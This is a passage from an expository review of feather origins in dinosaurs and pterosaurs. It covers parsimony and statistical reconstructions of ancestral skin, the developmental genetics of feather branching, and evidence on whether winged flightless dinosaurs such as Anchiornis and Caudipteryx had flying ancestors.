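The three ornithischians with known filaments had quite different skin coverings. *Tianyulong*, a small plant-eater from the Early Cretaceous of China, had long single filaments. It belonged to the heterodontosaurids, an early branch of the ornithischians. *Kulindadromeus*, from the Middle Jurassic of Siberia, had the most varied skin of the three. *Integumentary structures in Kulindadromeus* (Godefroit, 2020) describes small scales on the lower leg and foot, larger overlapping scales on the tail, long single filaments on the head and chest, and compound structures on the upper arm and thigh. Some of the compound structures consist of several filaments growing from one plate. Xu and Barrett regard these as less secure evidence of feathers because no theropod or pterosaur has anything like them.

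*Psittacosaurus* had bristles along the top of its tail and scales over much of the rest of its body. *Cellular structure of dinosaur scales reveals retention of reptile-type skin* (2024) examined the scaly skin of a young animal. The skin is invisible in ordinary light but glows under ultraviolet, and silica replaced it so finely that layers of cells survive. Its horny outer layer was 25 to 60 micrometres thick, compared with 5 to 10 in the unscaled skin of living birds. That layer was only about 10 to 20 cells deep, and neighbouring cells had fused into sheets, as they do in living reptiles. In living birds, skin that relies on keratin for protection usually has many more layers, so the paper infers that this skin was tough because it contained the harder proteins found in reptile scales.

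The team proposed that the animal had reptile-type skin where it had scales and bird-type skin where it had bristles. *Kulindadromeus* and the theropod *Juravenator* also had both scales and filaments, so the common ancestor of ornithischians and theropods may have had both too. Some of the losses in the early-origin scenario would then be less drastic, because a lineage could have kept a few filaments on parts of the body where the covering rarely fossilises.

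However, the specimen preserves no bristles, so the bird-type skin beneath the bristles is an assumption. Xu and Barrett suggest checking it on the *Psittacosaurus* fossil that does have bristles. Bird-type skin there would support a single early origin, and reptile-type skin would count against it. Traces of follicles would be even stronger evidence for a single origin, but their absence would be only weak evidence against it, since the earliest feathers may have lacked them.

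Ornithischian skin could also produce other kinds of outgrowth. In 2026 palaeontologists reported hollow spikes in the skin of *Haolong*, a Chinese iguanodontian related to the duck-bills. Its lineage lies deep within a mostly scaly part of the ornithischian tree, which suggests that the spikes were a new kind of outgrowth that evolved in scaly skin, as filaments would have done under the late-origin scenario.

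### Counting gains and losses

The simplest way to estimate an extinct ancestor's covering is parsimony, which looks for the history with the fewest or cheapest changes. Here is a small version of the problem, with most of the family tree left out:

- Crocodiles have scales and are the outgroup, a relative outside the group in question that indicates what its ancestor started with.
- Pterosaurs have filaments and branch off first within Avemetatarsalia.
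- Among the ornithischians, *Tianyulong* has filaments. Suppose for the moment that all the others have scales.
- Sauropodomorphs have scales. Their closest relatives, the tetanuran theropods, have filaments.

If filaments arose once, in the common ancestor of pterosaurs and dinosaurs, there was one gain and two losses, one in ornithischians other than *Tianyulong* and one in sauropodomorphs. If that ancestor had scales, pterosaurs, *Tianyulong* and tetanurans each gained filaments separately, which makes three gains. Both histories have three changes, so they tie if a gain and a loss count equally.

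The answer therefore depends on how easily filaments disappear. If a gain counts as 1 step and a loss as *c* steps, one origin takes 1 + 2*c* steps and three origins take 3, so one origin takes fewer steps whenever *c* is less than 1. If instead a gain has probability *p* on any branch and a loss has probability *q*, both small, one origin has a probability of roughly *pq*² and three origins roughly *p*³, a ratio of (*q*/*p*)². A single origin is then four times as likely as three if losses are twice as likely as gains, and a quarter as likely if losses are half as likely as gains.

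A single origin would be more likely if filaments were easier to lose than to evolve. But evolving them may have been easy too, if these animals shared the genes for growing skin outgrowths. Adding or removing a few animals also changes the break-even point, as the table shows.

| Tree | One origin | Separate origins | One origin is cheaper if a loss costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five groups above | 1 gain, 2 losses | 3 gains | 1 gain |
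| Add *Kulindadromeus*, between scaly armoured dinosaurs and scaly duck-bills | 1 gain, 3 losses | 4 gains | 1 gain |
| Add an early theropod with scales | 1 gain, 3 losses | 3 gains | ⅔ of a gain |
| Add an early sauropodomorph with filaments | 1 gain, 2 losses | 4 gains | 1½ gains |
| Leave out the crocodiles | 2 losses | 3 gains | 1½ gains |

*Kulindadromeus* does not help decide between the two histories, because it adds one gain if filaments arose separately and one loss if they arose once. Skin from an early theropod or sauropodomorph could favour either history, but it is missing for the earliest members of both groups. If crocodiles are left out, there is no longer a reason to assume that the line began with scales, so a filamented ancestor does not require a gain within the tree.

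### What the statistical studies found

Published studies use many more animals and replace the fixed costs with rates of change estimated from the data. They also assign each branch a duration, since a change is more likely over 40 million years than over 2 million. In the best-known early attempt, *Evolution of dinosaur epidermal structures*, Barrett, Evans and Campione (2015) applied such models to a large database of dinosaur skin traces. In the Royal Ontario Museum's *Origins of feathered dinosaurs more complex than first thought*, Barrett concludes that most dinosaurs, "including the ancestor of all dinosaurs, were probably scaly". On this view, the quills and filaments of ornithischians evolved separately from feathers. In *On the Ancestry of Feathers in Mesozoic Dinosaurs*, Campione, Barrett and Evans (2020) again found several origins.

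Yang and colleagues objected that the 2015 result held only if one assumed beforehand that the filaments of pterosaurs and dinosaurs were different structures. They added four pterosaurs to the 74 dinosaurs in the database and treated the filaments of both groups as the same kind of structure. In their best-fitting model, the common ancestor had filaments, probably single ones. The result was the same when they used a rival family tree that pairs ornithischians with theropods. They were cautious about it because changing how they rooted the tree could make the ancestor scaly, and because they could not adequately estimate how often one type of covering turned into another. In *Pterosaurs had feathers*, members of the team write that they "intended to challenge the orthodoxy", partly because very different animals use the same genes to form skin outgrowths.

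In 2025 Cockx and colleagues tried to find out why the studies disagreed. The team included Michael Benton, who had worked on the 2018 pterosaur study. They varied the outgroup, the branch lengths, the categories of covering and the model of change, and found that each of these except the categories could substantially alter the answer.

Changing the outgroup has a similar effect to leaving out the crocodiles. When gains and losses could each have their own rate, the analysis reconstructed a filamented common ancestor with one or two extinct reptiles as the outgroup, but a scaly one with three. Yang and colleagues used a single outgroup, Cincotta's team used none in its *Tupandactylus* study, and both let every rate differ. These choices probably explain much of the support those studies found for an early origin.

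Cockx and colleagues combined 21 models with three ways of dating the branches. Only 7 of the 63 combinations produced a common ancestor with filaments, and 5 of those 7 results were highly uncertain. With one of the three dated trees, all 21 models favoured a scaly ancestor, with likelihoods of about 76% to over 99%. The best-fitting model implied that filaments originated at least three times, once each among pterosaurs, ornithischians and the group that contains theropods and sauropodomorphs.

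The 63 combinations are not fully independent, because they all use the same fossils and the same branching order. Cockx and colleagues also tested the models by hiding the covering of one animal at a time, estimating it from the rest, and measuring how much probability the model gave to wrong answers. The average ranged from about 33% to 45%. With six types of covering to choose from, that is much better than guessing, but the error is still large even for an animal whose relatives' coverings are known. The common ancestor is at the base of the tree, with no known coverings nearby to guide the estimate.

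The way researchers record fossils may also bias the results towards several origins. An animal whose only preserved skin is a scaly patch goes into the data as scaled, even if it had bristles elsewhere, as *Psittacosaurus* did. If many ornithischians had mixed coverings, the models include losses that never happened. Cockx and colleagues record only the most complex covering known for each animal and regard this as a major limitation. Later origins currently have better statistical support, but one well-preserved Triassic fossil could change that.

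### Complex outgrowths on unrelated reptiles

The case for a single origin often depends on the premise that feathers are too elaborate to have evolved more than once. The University of Portsmouth's *Naked prehistoric monsters evidence that prehistoric flying reptiles probably had feather refuted* uses this reasoning to explain why the pterosaur dispute matters. If pterosaurs had feathers, the first feathers must have appeared in an ancestor they shared with dinosaurs. The premise is much stronger for vaned feathers, with their barbs and hooklets, than for simple filaments.

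*Mirasaura* is a test of that premise. In 2025 a team led by Stephan Spiekman and Rainer Schoch described this small reptile from the Middle Triassic of France, about 247 million years old. A tall crest of long, overlapping, plume-like outgrowths ran along its back, and the outgrowths contained melanosomes. It was neither a pterosaur nor a dinosaur, and its lineage was far from birds. Its outgrowths had a ridge down the middle but no branches, so they were not feathers. *Evo Devo of the Vertebrates Integument* describes the old idea that the long outgrowths along the back of *Longisquama*, another Triassic reptile, were elongated scales that showed how a scale could have stretched into a feather.

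*Mirasaura* is good evidence that reptiles could evolve large, pigmented skin outgrowths more than once, and that they did so very early. It makes separate origins in pterosaurs, ornithischians and theropods less surprising, but it does not show that their filaments evolved separately. It is also not evidence that branched filaments evolved more than once, and branching is the main reason for linking pterosaur filaments to bird feathers.

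Xu and Barrett describe an intermediate possibility, deep homology. The common ancestor of pterosaurs and dinosaurs may have had no filaments but carried a network of genes that could produce them. Several lineages could then have evolved filaments independently using that network. The 2024 *Psittacosaurus* team prefers a single origin, but it also thinks that feathers grew by very similar processes in the different groups, however many times they arose. If the intermediate view is right, the Triassic ancestor had no filaments whose function we could look for. The genes would have had another role, perhaps in growing scales, and filaments would have evolved for separate reasons in each lineage.

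## What growing feathers show about the order in which feather forms evolved

Biologists can follow how feathers grow in bird embryos, cell by cell, and interfere with the process. This gives them evidence about the order in which feather forms evolved that doesn't depend on the ages of fossils or the shape of the family tree. Some steps in feather growth work only on structures that other steps have already made, so they could not have evolved first.

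### How a feather grows

A chick hatches after about 21 days in the egg and forms its feathers mostly in the second week. Cooper and Milinkovitch (2025), in *In vivo sonic hedgehog pathway antagonism temporarily results in ancestral proto-feather-like structures*, imaged this process in chicken embryos:

1. The outer skin thickens into a small disc, the placode, above a cluster of cells in the deeper skin. Chemical signals between the cells space the placodes evenly. By day 9 they cover the back.
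2. Each placode grows outward into a bud, a tube of outer skin around a soft core. Buds are growing across the body by day 10 and cover the wings by day 11.
3. The wall of the tube divides lengthwise into barb ridges, which will become the barbs. On the wing, lines of crowded cells mark the future ridges by day 12.
4. The skin around the base of the bud sinks inward and forms the follicle. On the wing this begins on about day 13.
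5. The cells of the bud fill with keratin, the tough protein of feathers, and harden. Later the outer sheath falls away and the barbs spread out.

New tissue comes from the collar, a ring of dividing cells at the bottom of the follicle. The collar is unbranched, and the ridges form just above it. In a down feather the ridges run straight up the tube. In a vaned feather they slant around it towards the front, where they merge into one thick ridge that becomes the shaft. A vaned feather therefore grows rolled up in its sheath and flattens only when the sheath comes off. Most of a chick's first feathers are down, and the same follicles later produce vaned feathers.

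This way of growing counts against theories, such as Regal's, that feathers evolved from split scales. In a reptile embryo, according to National Geographic's *feather evolution*, only the cells at the back edge of the placode grow, which produces a flat scale. In a bird embryo, a whole ring of cells grows and produces a tube. The outside and inside of that tube become the two faces of a vane, whereas both faces of a scale are outer skin. Feathers and scales probably share the placode, but vanes are not split scales.

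### Prum's five stages

Richard Prum based a theory of feather evolution on this growth process in *Development and evolutionary origin of feathers* (1999), and he and Alan Brush defended it in *The Evolutionary Origin And Diversification Of Feathers* (2002). They reasoned that if one step in growth needs the product of another, the step that makes the product must have evolved earlier or at the same time. They did not rely on the discredited idea that an embryo replays the history of its ancestors.

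| Stage | New step in growth | Resulting form | Fossils that resemble it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | An undivided ring of cells grows outward | Hollow, unbranched tube | Filaments of *Sciurumimus* |
| II | The tube wall divides into barb ridges | Tuft of barbs joined at the base | Tufts on *Sinosauropteryx* and *Anchiornis* |
| III | Ridges slant and merge into a shaft; ridges also form barbules | Shaft with barbs, or tuft with barbules, then both together | Side-branched filaments of *Dilong* and *Sinornithosaurus* |
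| IV | Barbules on the two sides of a barb become different | Closed vane, held together by hooklets | Symmetric vanes of *Caudipteryx*, though without visible hooklets |
| V | The starting point of new barb ridges shifts around the tube | Asymmetric vane and other special forms | Foot feathers of *Microraptor* |

Barbs develop from ridges that form when the tube wall divides, so the tube had to come before barbs. The shaft forms where ridges merge, and barbules form from cells within each ridge, so both depend on ridges. A closed vane requires a shaft that holds the barbs in a row and two kinds of barbule, one with hooklets and one that the hooklets catch on.

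The order is less strict for the last step. An asymmetric vane needs a shaft with barbs on both sides, but it can grow without hooklets. Asymmetry could in principle have evolved in an open vane, although air would have leaked through it.

Feather growth also doesn't show whether the shaft or the barbules evolved first, because each needs only barb ridges to form. Some biologists doubt that a tuft of bare barbs ever existed. They argue that a ridge forms barbs and barbules in a single, inseparable process, in which case stage II would have had barbules from the start. Fossils are poor evidence on this question, because flattening often hides fine branches.

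Fossils of two dinosaurs support the model because they show the kind of intermediate form it predicts. In 2001 Xing Xu, Zhonghe Zhou and Prum reported branched filaments on *Sinornithosaurus*, and in 2004 Xu's team reported them on *Dilong*, an early relative of tyrannosaurs. The first report was not a fully independent test because Prum co-wrote it, but in later finds, simple forms also appeared on lineages that branched off early and vanes on later ones.

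Maderson and Hillenius, in *Exploding the myth of tubular feathers*, rejected the model. They objected that its sequence of novelties could not be tested, that it neglected the roles that parts of a feather play in growth and in the life of the animal, and that neither living reptiles and birds nor fossils supported it. They argued that a feather needed only one new mechanism. Their objection about fossils looks weaker now. The sequence can also be tested, since a closed vane on an animal whose lineage split off before branched feathers evolved would count heavily against it. Their objection about the life of the animal is stronger, because Prum describes the model as "functionally neutral", so it does not explain why natural selection would have favoured any of the forms.

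### The signals that mark out barbs

The case that stage II evolved before stage III is stronger if a vaned feather uses the same signals that divide a simple tube, plus others. Research on these signals has focused mostly on two proteins, Sonic hedgehog (Shh) and bone morphogenetic protein 2 (Bmp2), which pass from cell to cell and change how the receiving cells grow. Both also act in many other organs.

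In *Shh‐Bmp2 signaling module and the evolutionary origin and diversification of feathers*, Harris, Fallon and Prum (2002) compared where the genes Shh and Bmp2 are active in young feathers, in the scales on birds' feet and in alligator scales. In all three, the genes have the same front-to-back arrangement in the early outgrowth. Feathers also have stripes of activity that run up the tube between the future barb ridges. The stripes appear before the ridges are fully formed, so they could act as a template.

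Harris and colleagues then raised the levels of the two signals in growing feathers. Shh and Bmp2 had opposite effects on cell division and on how far the cells matured. Bmp signalling was necessary and sufficient to hold Shh activity down, and barb ridges could not form properly without Shh. Other researchers used a virus to carry genes into regrowing flight feathers and found that this is partly because Shh causes the cells between neighbouring ridges to die, which opens the gaps between barbs. When they blocked Shh, a web of tissue remained between the barbs.

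In 2005 Harris's group worked with the theorist Hans Meinhardt to explain how the two signals could produce evenly spaced stripes without any outside plan:

1. Shh increases its own production, so a small local excess grows.
2. Shh also increases the production of Bmp2, which spreads further and suppresses Shh in the surrounding cells.
3. Beyond the reach of that suppression, another peak of Shh can form. Around the ring at the base of the feather, the result is a circle of regularly spaced peaks.
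4. As the feather grows, each peak leaves a stripe behind it, and the stripes mark the boundaries between ridges.

The number of barbs should then roughly equal the circumference of the tube divided by the spacing between peaks. A tube narrower than about one spacing would have no room for a repeating pattern and would stay unbranched. The first branching might therefore have needed a wider filament rather than a new signal, although nobody has tested this.

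The simulation produced a down feather with these two signals alone. A vaned feather needed another short-range inhibitor and a difference between the front and back of the tube. This supports Prum's order, because the mechanism for a vane is the mechanism for down with these two additions.

This explanation has a serious gap, however. If Shh were the activator, forcing a feather to produce more of it should add branches, but *Diverse feather shape evolution enabled by coupling anisotropic signalling modules* (2017) points out that nobody had produced extra branches this way. Two other candidates, Noggin and Spry4, can increase branching but are active in the wrong places. Bmp looks well supported as the inhibitor, but the activator may be an unidentified protein. *Contraction of basal filopodia controls periodic feather branching* (2018) reports that movement also plays a role, as tiny projections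 at the base of the skin cells contract and help to shape the branches. There is therefore better evidence that barbs arise from a self-organising pattern than that Shh starts it.

The comparison with alligators is more secure, and it shows a change of function among genes. Prum argues in *Mechanisms of Innovation in Evolution of Feathers* that the Shh and Bmp2 pairing helped form scales in the ancestors of crocodiles and birds, and that evolution repeatedly co-opted it to make new feather parts. In Gould and Vrba's terms, the pairing would be an exaptation for making barbs. Researchers can observe both roles in living animals, which they cannot do with the first use of a filament. But alligators have the pairing and no filaments, so finding it in two groups is not evidence that their common ancestor had feathers.

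### The gradient that makes a shaft

A down feather is radially symmetric, meaning it looks much the same from every side, while a vaned feather has a left and a right half. In 2006 Zhicao Yue and colleagues investigated what turns one form into the other. They found that a signalling protein called Wnt3a is more concentrated on one side of the tube in flight feather follicles but not in down feather follicles. They tested the protein's effect in three ways.

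When researchers suppressed the Wnt3a gradient throughout the follicle, a feather that would normally have had two halves grew radially symmetric. When they added a source of Wnt3a at one point, the barb ridges turned towards it and formed an extra shaft. They also exchanged the dermal papilla, the knot of deeper tissue at the base of the follicle, between small vaned feathers on the wing and downy feathers on the breast. The new feather's symmetry and Wnt3a gradient both matched the papilla's place of origin.

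These experiments are stronger evidence than a comparison of gene activity, because removing the gradient eliminated the symmetry and adding a source created a new shaft. They show that the outer skin cells are not committed in advance to one type of feather. They also support the claim that the shaft forms from rearranged barb ridges, as stage III requires. A feather can lose its two halves and still have barbs, but these results don't suggest that a shaft can form without ridges.

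The result is also relevant to how down evolved into vaned feathers, which Persons and Currie tried to explain by sexual selection. If a gradient across the tube controls the direction of the ridges, a slightly steeper gradient might produce a slightly more one-sided tuft, so the vane could have evolved gradually. This is plausible, but it goes beyond the experiments, which compared strongly altered feathers with normal ones. Even if the change in growth was easy, the intermediate feather may not have been useful.

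Differences in retinoic acid, a relative of vitamin A, also help to make the two sides of the finished vane unequal. Like the gradient of Wnt3a, these differences act on barbs that the branching process has already begun to form.

### Blocking Shh in the egg

Cooper and Milinkovitch altered Shh signalling in whole embryos, whereas most earlier work altered single follicles or pieces of skin in a dish. On day 9 they cut a window in the eggshell and injected a vein with sonidegib, a cancer drug that blocks Smoothened, a protein cells need in order to respond to Shh. Control embryos received only the solvent.

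| Dose | Survived until examined | Wing buds on day 14 | Plumage just after hatching | Plumage 49 days after hatching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 55 | Long, with barb ridges and deep follicles | Complete | Complete |
| 100 µg | 34 of 76 | Slightly shorter, with barb ridges | A little sparse | Complete, with slightly smaller flight feathers |
| 200 µg | 31 of 86 | Shorter, with shallower follicles | Large bare patches | Complete except for most flight feathers |
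| 300 µg | 30 of 93 | Small lumps without barbs or follicles, some fused together | Large bare patches | Complete except for most flight feathers |

Within a day, on day 10, the two higher doses of the drug had made *Shh* active in broad stripes in the skin instead of in one spot for each feather. The spots returned by day 11, but the buds had fallen behind and grew slowly. On day 13, at the highest dose, the lengthwise stripes that mark out barbs were much reduced. By day 17 the treated embryos had long feathers again, but they were shorter and sparser than normal.

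The bare patches on the chicks contained deformed, dormant follicles, which became active before day 49, perhaps at the first moult. Cooper and Milinkovitch suggest that stem cells in the follicles allowed this recovery. Only the flight feathers did not recover, and smaller ordinary vaned feathers grew in their place. Busby, Aceituno and colleagues (2020), in *Sonic hedgehog specifies flight feather positional information in avian wings*, had already found that Shh in the early wing bud determines where flight feathers will form, apparently by a mechanism that first laid out the digits. A brief loss of the signal at the wrong time could therefore permanently remove flight feathers but leave the bird able to grow other vaned feathers.

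Many of the embryos died, but the drug probably did not stunt feathers simply by making the embryos ill. In a rescue experiment, some embryos received sonidegib and also a drug that activates Smoothened. If they received the second drug on day 9 or 10, their buds were long and branched by day 14. If they received it on day 11, the buds were branched but shorter. The feathers recovered even though survival to day 14 was no better than with sonidegib alone (15–23%, compared with 27%). Gene measurements also showed that sonidegib had made the Shh pathway less active.

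The findings after hatching are less certain. Of the embryos assigned to hatch, only two of ten survived at the highest dose and three of ten at the middle dose. The evidence for recovery by day 49 and for the lasting loss of flight feathers therefore comes from very few birds, although the results at the two doses agree.

### Why a blocked feather is not an ancestral one

Cooper and Milinkovitch describe the unbranched buds as "akin to proto-feathers" and take them as evidence that changes in Shh signalling helped simple filaments evolve into branched feathers. The experiment shows that chickens need this pathway to make barbs on time, but it is much weaker evidence about what changed in dinosaurs. Blocking any process that barbs depend on could produce an unbranched bud, even if barbs first evolved through a change in something else.

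Another problem with the comparison is that the buds were short lumps, whereas dinosaur filaments were long, finished structures. A normal wing bud has no visible barb ridges before day 12 and no follicle before day 13, so the treated buds on day 14 look much like normal buds that stopped growing early. The drug also reduced growth in length, so the experiment did not isolate branching. The treatment did not produce a long, hardened, unbranched filament, which would be a closer match to stage I.

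The opposite experiment has a similar limit. In 2023 Cooper and Milinkovitch activated the Shh pathway in chicken embryos on day 11, and the small, rounded scales under the feet became feathers. These grew as down first and later as vaned feathers, without further treatment. The change may not repeat the evolution of scales into feathers. In *Evo Devo of the Vertebrates Integument*, the embryologist Danielle Dhouailly argues that these foot scales are feathers whose growth has stopped early. A gene called *En-1* helps to keep Shh low in the sole of the foot. On her account, raising Shh allows feathers to grow from skin that could already make them, and that ability evolved much later than reptile scales.

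### Follicles and fossil growth

Prum dates the origin of feathers to the first follicle, which puts the follicle in stage I. The chicken embryo does not clearly support this. On its wing, the lines that mark future barbs appear about a day before the follicle does, and the buds have grown outward for some time by then. This shows that a tube can begin to grow and divide without a follicle, which fits the suggestion, reported by Xu and Barrett, that follicles came after the first filaments. It does not prove that barbs are older than follicles, because the timing of development can shift during evolution.

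Whether early filaments had follicles matters because a follicle keeps a supply of cells from which a bird can replace a worn feather. Filaments without follicles may have grown continuously, or the animal may have replaced them in some other way. Without a follicle, the stage I tube could still have come first, but it would have been less like a modern feather than Prum's model implies.

Some fossil feathers also seem to have developed unlike those of modern birds, but the best-known case, *Similicaudipteryx*, a relative of *Caudipteryx*, is disputed. In 2010 Xu and colleagues described a young specimen whose large wing and tail feathers were ribbon-like near the base and vaned only towards the tip, while an older animal had ordinary vanes. They proposed that the dinosaur's feathers changed form with age more than those of any living bird do. Prum replied that the young animal was moulting.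 A new feather, or pin feather, emerges from its sheath tip first, so a half-grown one has an open vane at the end and a narrow, closed tube below. Later studies have also identified the ribbons as pin feathers. If they are right, this dinosaur grew feathers much as birds do.

Early birds may also have grown feathers differently from living birds. An enantiornithine hatchling in amber had well-developed wing feathers but a thin body covering, and its first feathers were more like adult body feathers than down. Some living birds show similar features, so the difference may be small. Several other enantiornithines had pin feathers spread widely over the body. Xu and Barrett conclude from such cases that feather growth was more flexible early on than it is today.

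Such flexibility weakens any argument that relies on when a modern chick grows each kind of feather, such as when vaned feathers replace down. It weakens Prum's argument from dependence much less. A dinosaur could have grown its first vaned feathers earlier or later in life, but the barbs of those feathers still had to form before a shaft could hold them in a row. The argument could still be wrong about an extinct animal that grew a similar form by a different route. The broad filaments of *Yutyrannus* and the plates with several filaments on *Kulindadromeus* may be examples.

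Feathers can also become simpler. The bristles around the eyes and mouths of living birds have few barbs, but they evolved from more complex feathers. A plain filament on a fossil could therefore be either a stage I feather or a simplified later one, and telling which depends partly on the animal's position on the family tree.

### The order of forms and the order of functions

How feathers grow limits what the earliest ones could have done, because an unbranched tube could not form a surface that pushes against air. Any theory that the first feathers were vanes, as Regal thought possible, has to account for how a vane could form before barbs existed. The model is also consistent with the fossil evidence that branching came too late to help the first sparse coats hold heat.

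Very different histories of function fit the same stages. In one, the tube and the tuft kept the animal warm, the vane attracted mates, and the asymmetric vane helped in flight. In another, the tube sensed touch, the tuft was an ornament that incidentally held heat, and the vane covered eggs. Every experiment on Shh, Bmp2 and Wnt3a would give the same results for both, because these signals control how a feather forms, not which animals leave more offspring.

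The number of changes in form need not equal the number of changes in use. A coat could change from single filaments to tufts and become a better coat while its use stayed the same. A feather could also gain a new use with no change in form, as the black heron's wing feathers did when the bird began to fish in the shade of its wings.

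## Whether winged dinosaurs that could not fly had flying ancestors

The case that vaned feathers are older than flight depends heavily on *Caudipteryx* and *Anchiornis*. *Caudipteryx* had wings far too small to lift it, and many researchers doubt that *Anchiornis* could fly either. But both may have been secondarily flightless, meaning that, like ostriches, they had ancestors that could fly. If so, they inherited their vanes from flyers, and their small wings are not evidence of what vanes did before flight.

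The suspicion that these dinosaurs had flying ancestors dates from the first fossil finds. According to Scientific American's *Dinosaur Discovery Shows Feathers Came Before Flight*, some critics of the early finds from Liaoning in north-eastern China claimed that they were flightless birds, not dinosaurs. Few researchers now doubt that they were dinosaurs, but their ancestors may still have flown, because flight may be older than birds.

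Whether the known fossils show that vaned feathers came before flight depends on where flight began in the family tree. The line leading to *Caudipteryx* split off before the paravians (birds and their nearest relatives). If flight began within the paravians, *Caudipteryx* had no flying ancestors, and vanes are older than flight. If flight began in the common ancestor of all pennaraptorans, the larger group that includes *Caudipteryx* and the paravians, every animal known to have had vaned feathers descended from a flyer. Filaments are older than flight in either case, because *Sinosauropteryx* and the tyrannosaurs, which had them, belong to lines that split off even earlier.

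Even the position of *Caudipteryx* is not completely certain. Xu (2026), in *A new feathered dinosaur from Early Cretaceous of northern China*, notes that most researchers place its group, the oviraptorosaurs, outside the paravians, but a few have argued that they belong on the bird line. If so, *Caudipteryx* could be a flightless bird with flying ancestors, somewhat like an ostrich.

### Counting flight feathers

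In 2024 the ornithologist Yosef Kiat and Jingmai O'Connor proposed a way to tell whether an extinct animal flew and whether its ancestors did. Their study in *PNAS* compared the wing and tail feathers of hundreds of living bird species. The most useful were the primaries, the large feathers that grow from the hand and form the outer part of the wing.

Living birds that fly have between nine and eleven primary feathers on each wing, whether they soar, hover or flap, and these feathers have asymmetric vanes. Flightless birds vary much more. Penguins have more than 40 small primaries and emus have none. The number of primaries evolves very slowly, while the shape of the vane changes sooner when a lineage stops flying. The number is therefore a clue to an animal's ancestry, and the shape to what the animal itself could do.

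Applied to fossils, the rule gives these results:

- *Microraptor* and *Archaeopteryx* had wing feathers like those of living flyers, so they could probably fly.
- *Caudipteryx* had nine primaries, as a flyer should, but their vanes were nearly symmetric. It could not fly, but its ancestors may have.
- *Anchiornis* and its close relatives, the anchiornithines, did not fit the pattern of living flyers, so they could not fly.

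Kiat and O'Connor concluded that flight probably evolved only once among dinosaurs, and that no known fossil preserves the earliest stages of the feathered wing. If they are right, studies that used *Caudipteryx* to test early uses of the wing relied on an animal whose ancestors had larger wings.

We can infer what *Anchiornis* and *Caudipteryx* could do with more confidence than whether their ancestors flew. All living birds, including the flightless ones, descend from flyers, so a survey of them cannot show how many primaries a winged animal would have had if none of its ancestors had flown. Perhaps the length of the hand and the spacing of the follicles made nine or ten large feathers likely from the start, and flight later kept the number from changing.

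Having nine to eleven primary feathers is stronger evidence of flying ancestors if few winged species without such ancestors have the same number. Suppose that 80% of flightless species with flying ancestors still have nine to eleven, and that a share *p* of winged species without flying ancestors do too. Finding that number in a species then multiplies the odds that its ancestors flew by 0.8 ÷ *p*, which is 8 if *p* is 10% but only 1.6 if *p* is 50%. Nobody knows *p*, because there is no winged dinosaur that all palaeontologists accept as having only flightless ancestors.

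### Xu's doubts about comparison with living birds

Xu's 2026 paper sets out why specialists so often disagree about inferring flight from fossils. Most of them compare a fossil with living animals or calculate the forces on its wings, and the two approaches can give opposite answers for the same animal. The shape of the limb bones of *Archaeopteryx* suggests that it was an active flyer, while its shoulder and the thin shafts of its feathers suggest that it flew weakly or not at all. Different researchers have cited its asymmetric feathers both for and against flight.

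Xu also warns that models based on today's air may underestimate what these animals could do, since denser air would have made flight easier. That could matter for an animal that was almost able to fly, but not for *Caudipteryx*. Lift is proportional to air density, so air 10% denser than today's would have raised the lift on its outstretched wings at full running speed from about 3% of its weight to about 3.3%.

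Xu proposes an "evolutionary approach" for cases where such comparisons fail. A new behaviour usually appears before the body has adapted to it, so the first flyers should look poorly equipped for flying, and researchers should look instead at the direction of change across the whole group. Early pennaraptorans had long forelimbs that could move sideways, large feathers, complex brains and high metabolic rates, and Xu thinks some kind of aerial behaviour is the simplest explanation for these traits together. He therefore argues that *Anchiornis* could fly. Its slender, symmetric wing feathers lay in several overlapping layers, which he suggests functioned together like a single layer of large asymmetric feathers.

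The approach rightly allows for poor flyers, but it makes the claim of flight harder to refute. If the general trend implies flight, features that would normally count against flight in a particular animal become signs of an early stage or a later reversal. The features Xu lists also have other uses. Long, mobile, feathered arms would have helped an animal brood, display or startle prey, and a high metabolic rate is useful to any active animal. Xu praises Kiat and O'Connor's study as an "excellent methodological template", although it reached the opposite conclusion about *Anchiornis*.

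### Moult in *Anchiornis*

Kiat and colleagues later tested whether *Anchiornis* could fly by looking at how it replaced its feathers. A fully grown feather is dead tissue and cannot heal, so a bird has to shed worn feathers and grow new ones, a process called moult. Each missing feather leaves a gap in the wing, and the pattern of gaps depends on how much the bird needs to fly.

| How wing feathers are replaced | Living birds that do this | Fossil evidence |
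|---|---|---|
| A few at a time, in order, with both wings matching | Most flying birds | Growing feathers in *Microraptor*; a disputed report in *Archaeopteryx* |
| All at once | Many waterfowl, which cannot fly until the new feathers grow | None established |
| Irregularly | Ostrich, flightless cormorant and kākāpō (a flightless parrot) | *Anchiornis* |

The team's study in *Communications Biology* examined nine *Anchiornis* fossils that preserve the colour pattern of the wings. In a complete wing the black tips of the white feathers line up, so the tip of a growing feather visibly falls short of the row. The team found growing feathers scattered through the wings, without the regular order of a flying bird's moult, and concluded that *Anchiornis* could not fly.

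The black tips matter because growing feathers are easy to misidentify. Kaye, Pittman and Wahl (2020), in *Archaeopteryx feather sheaths reveal sequential center-out flight-related molting strategy*, shone a laser on an *Archaeopteryx* fossil and saw what they took to be the sheaths of new feathers. The sheaths were one feather apart and in matching positions on both wings, as in living falcons, which replace their feathers from the middle of the row outwards. *Reinterpretation of purported molting evidence in the Thermopolis Archaeopteryx* disputes this and argues that one of the supposedly short feathers may be hidden behind its neighbour. The evidence for *Microraptor* is better, because one specimen has three growing primaries in a row. Science News' *This dinosaur may have shed its feathers like modern songbirds* presents this as a sign that *Microraptor* flew often.

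Moult is rare in fossils of early pennaraptorans. One explanation in *Rarity of molt evidence in early pennaraptoran dinosaurs* is that these animals replaced their feathers less than once a year, so fewer of them died with new feathers growing. Nine informative fossils of one species are therefore a good sample by the standards of the field. But each fossil records a single moment, and living birds also regrow feathers lost by accident anywhere in the wing. If a few of the growing feathers were replacing accidental losses, the moult would look more irregular than it was.

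Even a clear case of irregular moult is evidence mainly about the animal itself. It shows that gaps in the wing did *Anchiornis* little harm, as one would expect if it did not depend on flying, though a glider that rarely took to the air might have tolerated them too. Irregular moult cannot show whether its ancestors flew, because the ostrich, the flightless cormorant and the kākāpō all descend from flyers and probably lost an orderly moult once flight no longer mattered.

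*Anchiornis* could have reached the same state without any flying ancestors. *Reinterpretation of purported molting evidence* suggests that the first paravians may have moulted irregularly, and that an orderly moult evolved along with better flight. If so, *Anchiornis* kept the original pattern. Evidence of how an older relative moulted could distinguish these histories, since an orderly moult in the ancestors of *Anchiornis* would suggest that they needed their wings to fly.

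### *Changzhousaurus*

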